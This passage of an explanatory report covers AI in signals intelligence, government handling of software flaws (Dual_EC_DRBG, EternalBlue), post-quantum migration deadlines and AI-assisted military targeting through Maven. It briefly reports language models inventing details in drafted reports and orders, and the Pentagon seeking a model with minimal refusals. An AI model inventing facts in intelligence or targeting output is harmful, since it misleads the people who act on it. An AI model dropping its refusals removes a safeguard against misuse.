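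The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a programme that has since ended. It is not publicly known whether the agency now trains neural networks on foreign records, though it would be surprising if nobody had tried. An army can hinder analysis of its message traffic by sending dummy messages around the clock, so that the line looks equally busy in peace and in a crisis.

### Words, people and places

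Speech recognition turns an officer's unencrypted phone call into text, and a translation model translates the text into the analyst's language. The ACLU of Florida lists support for human language processing among the NSA's uses of AI. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept in 2015 described NSA systems that turned calls into rough, searchable text. The NSA doesn't publish error rates. Noisy lines and rare dialects make errors more likely, and an early error affects every later step. If the software gets a village's name wrong, the agency may link the call to the wrong place.

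Linking means working out who was speaking and where. Much of this is ordinary matching of a number to a subscriber, or a phone to the nearest mast. A language model can also make inferences. The NSA normally replaces Americans' names in its reports with labels such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants a name must make a formal request. Just Security warns that a model could work out the name from the surrounding details, leaving no record that anyone had asked for it.

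### Nine messages in ten thousand

The agency must then decide what an analyst reads first. "Volume has always been a problem," says David Imbordino, NSA's cybersecurity chief, in ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). He expects AI to help analysts find the useful parts faster.

If 10 messages in a million are relevant, a filter that catches 90% of them finds 9 and misses 1. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990, the analyst receives about 10,000 irrelevant messages along with the 9 relevant ones.

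Filtering still saves a great deal of time. At one minute per message, reading the whole million would take about eight years of full-time work, while reading the flagged ones takes about four weeks. If a second filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, it would cut the pile to about 108 messages, 8 of them relevant. In practice, two models will often misclassify the same messages. Ranking the messages by score also helps, because the analyst can start with the highest scores and stop when the messages are no longer useful.

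The missed message is harder to deal with, because someone who checks 10,000 of the rejected messages has only about a 1% chance of finding it. Collecting more messages can also make things worse. If the agency copies ten million messages with the same 10 relevant ones among them, the filter raises 100,000 false alarms. In GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, William Adkins of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, describes his agency's task as finding "more needles in bigger haystacks".

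If a model classifies a message as being about radar, someone can check whether it is. Just Security points out that nobody can check a prediction in the same way. If a model flags a man as dangerous and he never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped him.

### The report

CIA deputy director Michael Ellis has said that "AI coworkers" will help his analysts draft and edit their judgements, but won't do the thinking. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon, wants to automate how it sends out reports because AI is helping it produce more of them, according to *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026).

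American rules require finished intelligence reports to show the source of each claim and to separate what analysts know from what they infer. Just Security doubts that language models can comply, because they write from patterns in their training data and may answer the same question differently the next day. Requiring a model to use and cite a fixed set of documents should help, but no public evidence shows how well this works with intelligence material.

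Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, promises that a human will always "double-, triple-check" AI output, though he was talking mainly about compliance with the law (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026). Checking whether a report is true also takes time, and an analyst who receives ten times as many drafts has a tenth of the time for each.

### What the agencies disclose

Kosiba says the NSA has used AI for decades. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency planned to reorganise into five mission centres from October 2026. In a 2021 paper on AI ethics, GCHQ said the technology could help it map trafficking networks, detect disinformation and find malicious software. Neither agency has published tests that would let outsiders judge its systems.

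Much less is public about China. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama into a tool for military intelligence, but their paper doesn't prove that any unit used it. In September 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale (NSA 2026). Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, could give a state some of a frontier model's abilities without access to the model itself. The best evidence of operational use is still the GTG-1002 hacking campaign. Anthropic's account of it covers breaking into networks and sorting stolen data, but not processing intercepted signals.

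The evidence on Russia is also mostly about hacking. OpenAI and Microsoft said in 2024 that a group tied to Russian military intelligence had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar imaging. In 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used a Chinese open-weight model to write its commands, and attributed it with moderate confidence to the same group. Both states intercept signals on a large scale, so they have the same reasons as the NSA to automate the work.

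### Which frontier models they can use

Kosiba said the NSA wants "access to all the models" but wouldn't name the ones it uses. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can choose to give federal officials a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Kosiba wouldn't say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which on 1 May announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* reports that the department later added Oracle and that officials gave few details of how they would use the tools. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence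 Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the department has also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". An analyst studying malicious software has good reason to want a tool that rarely refuses, but reducing refusals also removes a safeguard against misuse.

Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in March the US government declared it a supply-chain risk. The NSA used Claude Mythos Preview anyway, according to an Axios report summarised in The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Axios also reported that British intelligence had access through AISI. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering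 NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that the ban on Anthropic didn't cover this work.

Later that month, parts of NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). By September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A California court rejected one of the government's two designations in August, but a Washington appeals court upheld the other at the end of September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In November, the government was still opposing Anthropic's request for a rehearing. It isn't public whether NSA still has any of the company's models.

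### Repair or exploit

An agency that searches for flaws will find some in software that its own country uses. It can report a flaw to the maker, who will fix it for everyone, including the agency's targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, which leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the White House's November 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at NSA, which notifies the other agencies. They have five working days to say whether they have a stake. A board with members from about ten departments and agencies then considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether the maker can fix it, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. The board votes if it can't agree, and an agency that loses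 can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. Otherwise, the board reviews the flaw every year.

The government said it disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023. It didn't say how many it kept secret, so nobody outside can tell how often the board decides against disclosure.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

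Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so computers make them with a random-number generator, which expands a short random seed into a long stream. NIST published one called Dual_EC_DRBG in a 2006 standard, with the NSA's help. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step, it combines its secret internal number with Q to make the output and with P to make the next internal number. Anyone who knows how P and Q are related can work out that next number from the output and predict all later output.

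The same trick works with small numbers. Let Q be 5 and P be 10, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The hidden relation is that 5³ leaves 10. If the internal number is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next internal number is 10⁷, which leaves 14. An eavesdropper sees only the 17. If he knows the 3, he calculates 17³, which also leaves 14. On a real curve, nobody can find the equivalent of the 3 by looking at P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have known it from the start. (The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities.)

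Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. In 2013, reporting based on Snowden's documents suggested that NSA had deliberately put the weakness there, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. NSA has never admitted knowing the relation, though its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency should have dropped the generator as soon as researchers raised the possibility.

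By then someone else had exploited the design. In 2015 Juniper Networks, whose firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG, found unauthorised code in its software. Researchers traced part of it to 2012, when somebody replaced Q with a different point. Whoever chose the new point could probably decrypt traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

The equities process would not have prevented any of this, because it deals with flaws that agencies discover, and the evidence here points to one that an agency arranged. If NSA thought only it could use the weakness, it overlooked how easily an intruder could alter it for their own use.

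### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft, according to the Washington Post. The NSA is widely reported to have warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals. The NotPetya attack in June also used it, and the White House later estimated the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion.

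The process exists for flaws like this one, but it isn't public whether a board ever reviewed it. An annual review might not have led NSA to disclose it, because an exploit that works so well would look worth keeping every year. Telling Microsoft years earlier would have left far fewer computers vulnerable to WannaCry, although defenders of NSA's choice can point out that many organisations hadn't installed the fix released 59 days before the attack.

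An intelligence agency can keep a software flaw secret most safely when nobody else is likely to find it. RAND, a research organisation, estimated in 2017 that outsiders find and disclose about 6% of a stock of secret flaws each year. AI probably makes that estimate too low. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports that the company Forescout spent at most $2,300 on AI model use to search ten pieces of networking software. Its system found 66 new flaws and rediscovered 33 of 82 known ones. That 40% rediscovery rate may overstate the system's ability, because the researchers had built its rules from earlier investigations. But a foreign intelligence service can prepare in the same way, with a much larger budget.

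By contrast, a much larger search by Palo Alto Networks reported 14,090 flaws in open-source software, of which only 85 matched anything in public records, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). So AI finds many flaws that people have not reported, and a rival's model may find one that an agency is keeping secret.

### When a company finds the flaw first

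AI companies can now find serious flaws before any government does, and the equities process doesn't bind them. Anthropic gave the US government advance copies of its attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES before publishing them in July. In publishing them, it asked what researchers should do if they found a flaw with immediate effects. By December, AI companies had faced that choice and told the government before the public.

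This weakens the government's control, because a company can publish a flaw that NSA would prefer to keep secret. It also gives NSA flaws that it didn't have to find, and NSA both advises Americans on encryption and wants to read foreign messages. The charter suits these flaws poorly because it is mainly about products, which a maker can patch, whereas products from thousands of makers may use the same cipher. The charter also allows agreements with private companies to restrict what the government discloses. Bill Wright of the technology company Everpure told MeriTalk that the government needs a formal process for cryptographic weaknesses found with AI.

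Since 2021, China has gone further by requiring makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, often before a fix exists. Disclosure is voluntary in the United States, but companies that sell to the government or are fighting it in court have reasons to cooperate.

The main argument for keeping flaws confidential is that fixing them takes time. Attackers can now build an exploit within hours of learning about a flaw, while Palo Alto Networks puts the average time to install a fix at 55 days. When researchers announced flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, some operators took government websites offline because they feared they couldn't install the fixes in time, according to Republic World's *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say*. Replacing a cipher takes much longer. In 2017 researchers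 found that Infineon chips generated weak RSA keys, and gave the company eight months before publishing so that work on a fix could start before criminals knew what to look for.

The Infineon case is also evidence against telling only a small circle about a flaw. Estonia used those chips in about 750,000 identity cards, but its government heard about the flaw only at the end of August, more than six months after Infineon did. People outside the circle can't protect themselves or check the claims of those inside it. Palo Alto Networks didn't name a single affected project, so outsiders have to take its count of 14,090 flaws largely on trust. A secret can also leak, as EternalBlue did, or someone else can find the same flaw. And if the government is in the circle, it may exploit the flaw while everyone else waits for a fix.

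Confidential disclosure is reasonable when someone is preparing a fix and a publication date is set. Google's security researchers normally give vendors 90 days, which is too short to replace a widely used cipher. Without a date, an agency could keep using the flaw to read traffic indefinitely, and outsiders would have no way to tell. Briefing independent cryptographers at the same time as the NSA, as Anthropic did with its lattice results, means at least some of the people who know about the flaw have no interest in using it.

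## Replacing encryption before stored messages can be read

Replacing a weak cipher protects only the messages sent afterwards. An enemy who tapped a radar station's cable last year still has the messages encrypted with the old cipher, and can keep them indefinitely in the hope of finding a way to read them. This strategy is called "harvest now, decrypt later".

### What the enemy must break

A recording of a session contains the key agreement, the signatures and the text encrypted with AES. To read the text, an enemy only has to break the key agreement, which gives him the AES key. Breaking the signatures wouldn't help him, because a forgery can't change a conversation that has ended.

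How much the enemy can read after breaking one key depends on how the session secrets were set up. If the station encrypted every session's secret with the same RSA key, the enemy can read all the sessions by finding that key's two primes. Most modern systems use fresh Diffie–Hellman numbers each time, so the enemy has to attack every session separately. A quantum computer that needed a week per session could open about 50 a year, and one that needed ten minutes could open about 50,000. Upgrading the encryption later doesn't protect sessions the enemy has already recorded, because the two sites can't change the copy on the enemy's disks.

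American agencies have become more definite about whether states collect encrypted data to decrypt later. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (August 2023) warned that attackers "could" target sensitive information now and decrypt it later. CBS News reports that in December 2026 NSA said adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information". There is no public proof of a specific recent case, but copying traffic from a cable leaves few traces.

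The best public evidence that states store what they can't read comes from the United States. American codebreakers began working on stored Soviet telegrams in 1943, in a project later called Venona, and were still working on wartime messages in 1980. NSA rules that the Guardian published in 2013 let the agency keep encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for cryptanalysis. China and Russia have the same reasons to store traffic, so NSA's claim is probably true. But nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much they keep.

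### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a test of whether an organisation is too late to replace its encryption. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the years the replacement will take, and z the years until an attack can break the current encryption. If x + y is greater than z, the enemy will be able to read some of the data while it still needs to be secret.

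Suppose x is 25, y is 9 and z is 20. The sum is 34, so the exposure is 14 years. That figure applies to the last message sent before the migration ends, and earlier messages do better:

| Message sent | Must stay secret until | Years in which the enemy can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years ago | Year 20 | 0 |
| Today | Year 25 | 5 |
| In year 5 | Year 30 | 10 |
| In year 9 | Year 34 | 14 |

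Even if the organisation replaced all its encryption overnight, a message sent today would still be exposed for five years, because the time it must stay secret (x) is longer than the time until the attack works (z). For most signatures x is close to zero, since a forger has to act while the other side is still checking the signature. The organisation therefore only has to replace those signatures before the attack works, which is one reason to replace key agreement first.

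Nobody knows z, the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption, and AI has made it harder to guess. According to quantum.security, the internet company Cloudflare set itself a deadline of 2029 in April 2026, after Google published new estimates for breaking 256-bit curves and the company Oratomic described a design with 10,000 qubits. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved the deadline to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. The first country with a code-breaking quantum computer is unlikely to announce it, as a CyberScoop article points out, so the rest of the world may find out late.

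If z in the example fell from 20 years to 10, the exposure would rise from 14 years to 24. Cutting the migration from nine years to four would reduce that by only five years. The replacement also has its own z. ML-KEM must remain unbroken until year 35 to protect a message sent in year 10, and by then AI systems will have had decades to look for a weakness like the one in HAWK.

AI may also shorten y, the time migration takes. Much of the work is finding the old cryptography, and Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes an AI tool the company built to search its own code for it. Governments start from a worse position. In 2024 the US Energy Department's chief information officer expected the department's migration to take a decade or more, according to FedScoop's *Prioritization, agility key to post-quantum standards implementation, US officials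 say*. A White House official added that automated tools can't reach some parts of government networks, so people have to search those by hand.

### The American programme

NSA sets the rules for classified and military networks, and a separate set of rules covers the rest of the government. NSA's list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), dates from 2022. It requires AES with 256-bit keys and the largest versions of the two lattice standards, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) gives the default dates, though particular products may have their own.

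The second set began on 22 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. It covers civilian agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems and excludes national security systems. Two days later, the budget office's director issued a memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), which added a 2035 date for everything else and gave agencies 120 days to submit a plan.

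| Deadline | Systems | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | National security systems | New purchases must resist quantum attack |
| End of 2030 | Most important civilian systems | Post-quantum key agreement |
| End of 2030 | Military systems | Support post-quantum cryptography or leave service |
| End of 2031 | Most important civilian systems | Post-quantum signatures |
| End of 2031 | Military systems | Use post-quantum cryptography throughout |
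| 2035 | Remaining civilian systems | Complete the migration |

The military dates come from the *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy allows exceptions. The June order also directed regulators to propose a rule requiring many government contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

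These dates are for finishing. NSA's December advisory, which followed the AI companies' disclosures, is about what to do first. It has six steps, which iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* and TecnoAndroid's *NSA, sei passi per accelerare la crittografia post quantistica* describe in detail:

1. Operators list every place where they use cryptography, from Wi-Fi to software signing. They deal first with anything that meets neither CNSA 2.0 nor its predecessor, CNSA 1.0.
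2. They move servers to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, turn on its post-quantum settings, and remove the weaker elliptic-curve and Diffie–Hellman options.
3. They upgrade their certificate authorities, the systems that sign statements of which public key belongs to whom.
4. They reissue certificates that depend on old algorithms and sign their software again with new ones.
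5. They install suppliers' updates, starting with machines that face the internet, and do not leave the old settings switched on.
6. They isolate whatever they can't upgrade, watch its traffic for old cryptography, and plan to fix or replace it.

NSA accepts the larger RSA keys and elliptic curves of CNSA 1.0 as a stopgap. They give some margin against improved attacks by ordinary computers, but a quantum computer that could break the smaller sizes would need to be only moderately larger to break these too. They also do little against harvesting, since an enemy can still store the traffic and decrypt it later. The Department of War says that longer keys for the old schemes don't count as quantum-resistant.

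### Other countries, and the share already protected

Britain's NCSC wants large organisations to have a migration plan by 2028 and finish migrating by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Germany's target is 2030 for critical infrastructure and Japan's is 2035 for government agencies, according to Palo Alto Networks' *NIST and PQC Readiness*. An EU roadmap from June 2025 asks member states to start by the end of 2026 and move high-risk systems by the end of 2030. The allies' dates are close to the American ones for civilian systems, but NSA's purchasing rule starts much earlier.

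China is choosing its own algorithms. In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited proposals from around the world for new public-key schemes, hash functions and block ciphers. China's timetable for replacing its old algorithms is much less clear from outside. The June order, meanwhile, directs American diplomats to encourage other countries to adopt the algorithms NIST has standardised.

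Web traffic has moved to post-quantum encryption faster than any of these plans require. Cloudflare found that 52% of the human web traffic it handled in 2025 used it. The share was over 65% by April 2026, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*, and 73% by December, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Browser makers and a few large network companies could make this change for everyone by updating their software. These figures don't include military networks, and they measure key agreement, which is the easier half of the change.

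Signatures are harder to replace than key agreement because a partial upgrade achieves so little. In Stern's comparison, if 99% of a network's devices can use the new key agreement, about 98% of the links between them are safe (0.99 × 0.99). But if 1% of the devices in a network of 100,000 still have old credentials, an attacker who can forge those can pose as any of 1,000 devices to all the others. The network is secure only after its owner has revoked the last old credential. Old methods must also be removed to prevent downgrade attacks, in which an attacker interferes with the start of a connection so that two modern machines fall back on a scheme the attacker can break (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

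### Hybrids

A hybrid runs an old scheme and a new one together. In the version common on the web, the two sides agree on one secret with X25519, which uses Curve25519, and another with ML-KEM-768. They feed both into a function that produces the session key. An enemy needs both secrets to compute the key, so he has to break both schemes. Similarly, the receiver of a hybrid signature checks two signatures and rejects the message if either fails.

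In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested the post-quantum candidate SIKE on real web connections, combining it with X25519. Researchers broke SIKE in 2022, but because of that combination, anyone who recorded the connections must still break X25519 to read them.

The old scheme adds very little data, so the main drawback is complexity. Engineers have to write, test and maintain two schemes and the code that combines them, and Vought's memo calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". The extra protection also lasts only until someone can break Curve25519, whether with a quantum computer or with whatever the AI companies found. After that, only ML-KEM protects the message. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. For a secret that must last 25 years, that should mean two post-quantum schemes.

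### Larger keys and different mathematics

CIRG also advises everyone to use the highest security level their application can support. This is a sensible margin against gradual improvements in code-breaking, but it may not be enough against a completely new method of attack.

Schemes based on different mathematics offer better protection, and for signatures they already exist. SLH-DSA, the third of NIST's 2024 standards, relies only on hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint, so a flaw in lattices would not affect it. However, its signatures take up between 7,856 and 49,856 bytes, compared with 4,627 for ML-DSA-87 and 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. CNSA 2.0 allows two hash-based schemes with smaller signatures, LMS and XMSS, for signing software. Each signature uses up one secret key, and a signer who accidentally reuses a key may let an attacker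 forge signatures. A manufacturer that signs a few updates a year can keep track of used keys, but a busy server might lose track after a crash.

There is less choice for key agreement. NIST has selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup to ML-KEM, and FrodoKEM uses unstructured lattices. CIRG wants standards bodies to approve more such schemes even if they are less efficient. On a fast connection nobody would notice the difference. On a radio link that carries 2,400 bits a second, it matters a great deal:

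| Key agreement | Data exchanged | Time at 2,400 bits a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X25519 | 64 bytes | 0.2 seconds |
| ML-KEM-768 | 2,272 bytes | 7.6 seconds |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 3,136 bytes | 10.5 seconds |
| FrodoKEM, at the level of ML-KEM-768 | about 31,000 bytes | 103 seconds |

### Cryptographic agility

Any of these choices may turn out to be wrong, so most advisers also recommend cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. Vought's memo says that programs should read the name of the algorithm from a settings file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new release. It also says that machines should exchange lists of the algorithms they support, and that the equipment that stores keys must be able to handle new types. NSA says devices also need spare memory and processing power, according to MeriTalk's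 *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

Few organisations are close to this kind of agility. The security company QuSecure told MeriTalk that when each application comes with its own cryptography, the owner has to update every one separately. Agility also brings a risk, because a machine that accepts many algorithms gives an attacker more to choose from in a downgrade attack, so the owner has to be just as ready to delete old ones.

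Cryptographic agility shortens y, the time a migration takes, for the next migration, but it can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. Hybrid encryption protects a recorded message if it was used when the message was sent and at least one of its two schemes holds. An organisation with long-lived secrets therefore has good reason to use both agility and hybrid encryption.

### Radios, satellites and weapons

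An administrator can switch a web server to ML-KEM in an afternoon, but a military radio may encrypt with a chip built for one set of algorithms, with no room for keys and messages many times larger than the old ones. The owner then has to replace the chip or the radio. The Department of War expects the change to affect nearly every deployed military asset in some way, including data links between aircraft, the transponders that identify friendly forces, and drones.

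The NSA must certify each new high-security encryption device before anyone can use it. Factories can build only a limited number each year, and engineers must then retest each weapon with the new part. Two radios can communicate securely only if they use the same encryption scheme, so a unit can't switch before the units and allies it works with. Technicians can't reach most satellites to replace a chip. The department plans to upgrade the satellites whose software allows it and to fix or retire the others by the deadline.

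The hardest part to change is the check that a device makes on its own software. Before installing an update, the device verifies the maker's signature with a public key that is often permanently built into the hardware. Anyone who learns to forge that signature can install their own software, and the department warns that such software might be impossible to detect on a weapon. The owner can't repair the check with an update, because the update would have to pass the same broken check. The NSA said in a December statement that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). A radio bought in 2026 could still be in use in 2046, so the January 2027 purchasing rule matters more than its modest wording suggests.

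Armed forces can also avoid public-key cryptography by delivering AES keys in advance. NSA already supplies keys for high-security devices, and a quantum computer would be little help against a 256-bit AES key. But the Department of War bars new commercial products that rely on this method and will phase out most existing ones by the end of 2030, mainly because more people and machines handle the keys and any of them could leak one. If two sites use a delivered key directly for a year, whoever steals it can read all of that year's recorded traffic. The department also rejects the use of quantum key distribution for security, a method that sends keys as quantum states of light. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Orders Rapid Shift to Post-Quantum Crypto* reports that the department's units may not even test it without an exception.

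### Mistakes made in a hurry

New cryptographic code has new bugs. The OpenSSL tool, for example, signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file when using ML-DSA, one of the schemes that everyone is now supposed to adopt quickly. US agencies need cryptographic products that have passed NIST's tests, and there is a backlog. A NIST official told Johnson, a reporter at CyberScoop, that clearing it was the fastest way to help. Under the June order, NIST must speed up the tests, but this is useful only if they still find the bugs.

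Organisations in a hurry may also take shortcuts. One might put a post-quantum encryption box in front of old equipment and leave the equipment unchanged. The Department of War tells its units to avoid this because messages are still vulnerable between the old equipment and the box. Or an administrator might reissue thousands of certificates over a weekend and leave half the machines unable to authenticate one another, which could cut off an army unit as effectively as jamming.

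Delay is also risky, because each month adds to the traffic that an enemy can store. How long to wait depends on how easily someone can undo a mistake. There is little reason to delay hybrid encryption on a web server, because if the new half has a bug, the old half usually still protects the connection, and the administrator can restore the previous settings in minutes. A faulty signature check in a radio's chip could disable the radio or leave it open to forged updates for the rest of its life, so the check deserves slow testing even if the radio arrives late.

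## AI in military planning, targeting and weapons

To destroy the radar station, an air force would have to find it, decide what to send against it and get a weapon there. Armed forces now use AI for all three tasks. The United States has combined much of this work in one system, Maven.

### Finding, planning and striking

Target identification usually relies on a neural network trained on images in which people have boxed and labelled tanks, launchers and radars. Given a new satellite image, the network draws its own boxes and gives each a label and a score, such as "radar, 0.83". Someone has to choose the score above which a box goes to an analyst. A threshold of 0.9 may miss a radar under a camouflage net, while 0.5 will catch more radars but also mistake more water tanks for radars. The network does badly on anything unlike its training images, so an enemy can fool it with decoys, nets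 and paint.

Military planners use decision-support systems to compare options. If a commander wants a station destroyed within two hours, for example, the system lists every aircraft and missile in range, removes those that lack the fuel, time or right warhead, and ranks the rest by risk and chance of success. Software could do this before language models existed. A language model lets an officer ask in ordinary words which option stays farthest from air defences, and it can draft the order. The model can also misread a report or invent a detail.

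AI in the weapon itself can follow a target or select one. In a drone with terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the camera picture. Software then finds the same patch in each new frame and steers to keep it centred, so the drone can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. An autonomous weapon searches an area and attacks whatever matches its criteria, without anyone marking the target. Such weapons predate modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, circles until it picks up an enemy radar signal and then dives on the source. The Phalanx gun on US warships has been able to shoot down missiles without a human command since 1980. Modern AI lets weapons look for vehicles and people too, which are much harder to tell apart than radar signals.

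### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Google was the first contractor but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The data company Palantir then built the present system. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes its main functions. An attack on the radar station would go roughly like this:

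1. Maven collects data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals.
2. Its detection software puts a yellow box around the station's antenna. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that nobody may strike.
3. The system combines the box with other information about the same spot, such as an intercepted radar signal. Two databases that copied the same old map will agree even where it is wrong.
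4. The station becomes a proposed target, and a recommender suggests an aircraft and a bomb.
5. A person checks the identification and the likely harm to civilians, and approves or rejects the strike.
6. After the strike, analysts look at new images to see whether the antenna is gone. If it isn't, the station goes back on the list.

Palantir says its software doesn't make decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*. In the spring of 2026, users could query Maven in ordinary language through Anthropic's Claude.

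Maven has spread quickly. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Most of the figures in the table come from officials quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) and in Tom's Hardware. The count for the first day of the 2026 war with Iran comes from Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

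| Measure | Figure | Who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users, January 2026 | about 50,000 | James Mazol, Pentagon |
| Users, September 2026 | over 100,000 | James Mazol, Pentagon |
| Target recommendations an hour | up to 1,000 | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
| Targets struck in Iran in the first 24 hours | more than 1,000 | US Central Command |
| Targets struck in Iran in 38 days | 13,000 | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief |
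| Targets a day in Iran after three weeks | 300 to 500 | Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank |

Tom's Hardware reports only 20,000 active users in March, so the Pentagon may be counting everyone with an account. It also reports that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. That comparison counts the targets they produced but doesn't measure how many were correct. The strike counts are for the whole campaign, and nobody has published how many of those strikes depended on Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Newsmax.

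Few accuracy figures are public, and they are less favorable. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since. A Tom's Hardware article reproduced on the forum SoylentNews cites a CSIS figure of 25% for the spread of errors in AI-assisted targeting, but doesn't explain what counts as an error.

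### Less time for each target

People who review Maven's proposals can run short of time, just like analysts with too many draft reports. Ten people reviewing proposals nonstop for 12 hours a day would have a combined 7,200 minutes each day.

| Proposals a day | Time for each |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 342 (the average number struck per day in Iran) | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 (the first day in Iran) | 7 minutes 12 seconds |
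| 24,000 (Whitworth's hourly rate, all day) | 18 seconds |

Ten reviewers is an assumption, because the real number is secret. With a hundred, each proposal in the last row would get three minutes. The actual review times in Iran also varied by target. Planners had probably studied many fixed targets, such as air bases, for years before the war, but a mobile launcher has to be checked before it moves.

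Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a wrong suggestion because a machine made it, a tendency called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with 80 students and a simplified flight simulator. The students watched gauges and responded to events, and half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it was very reliable but could fail, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, they followed it about 65% of the time.

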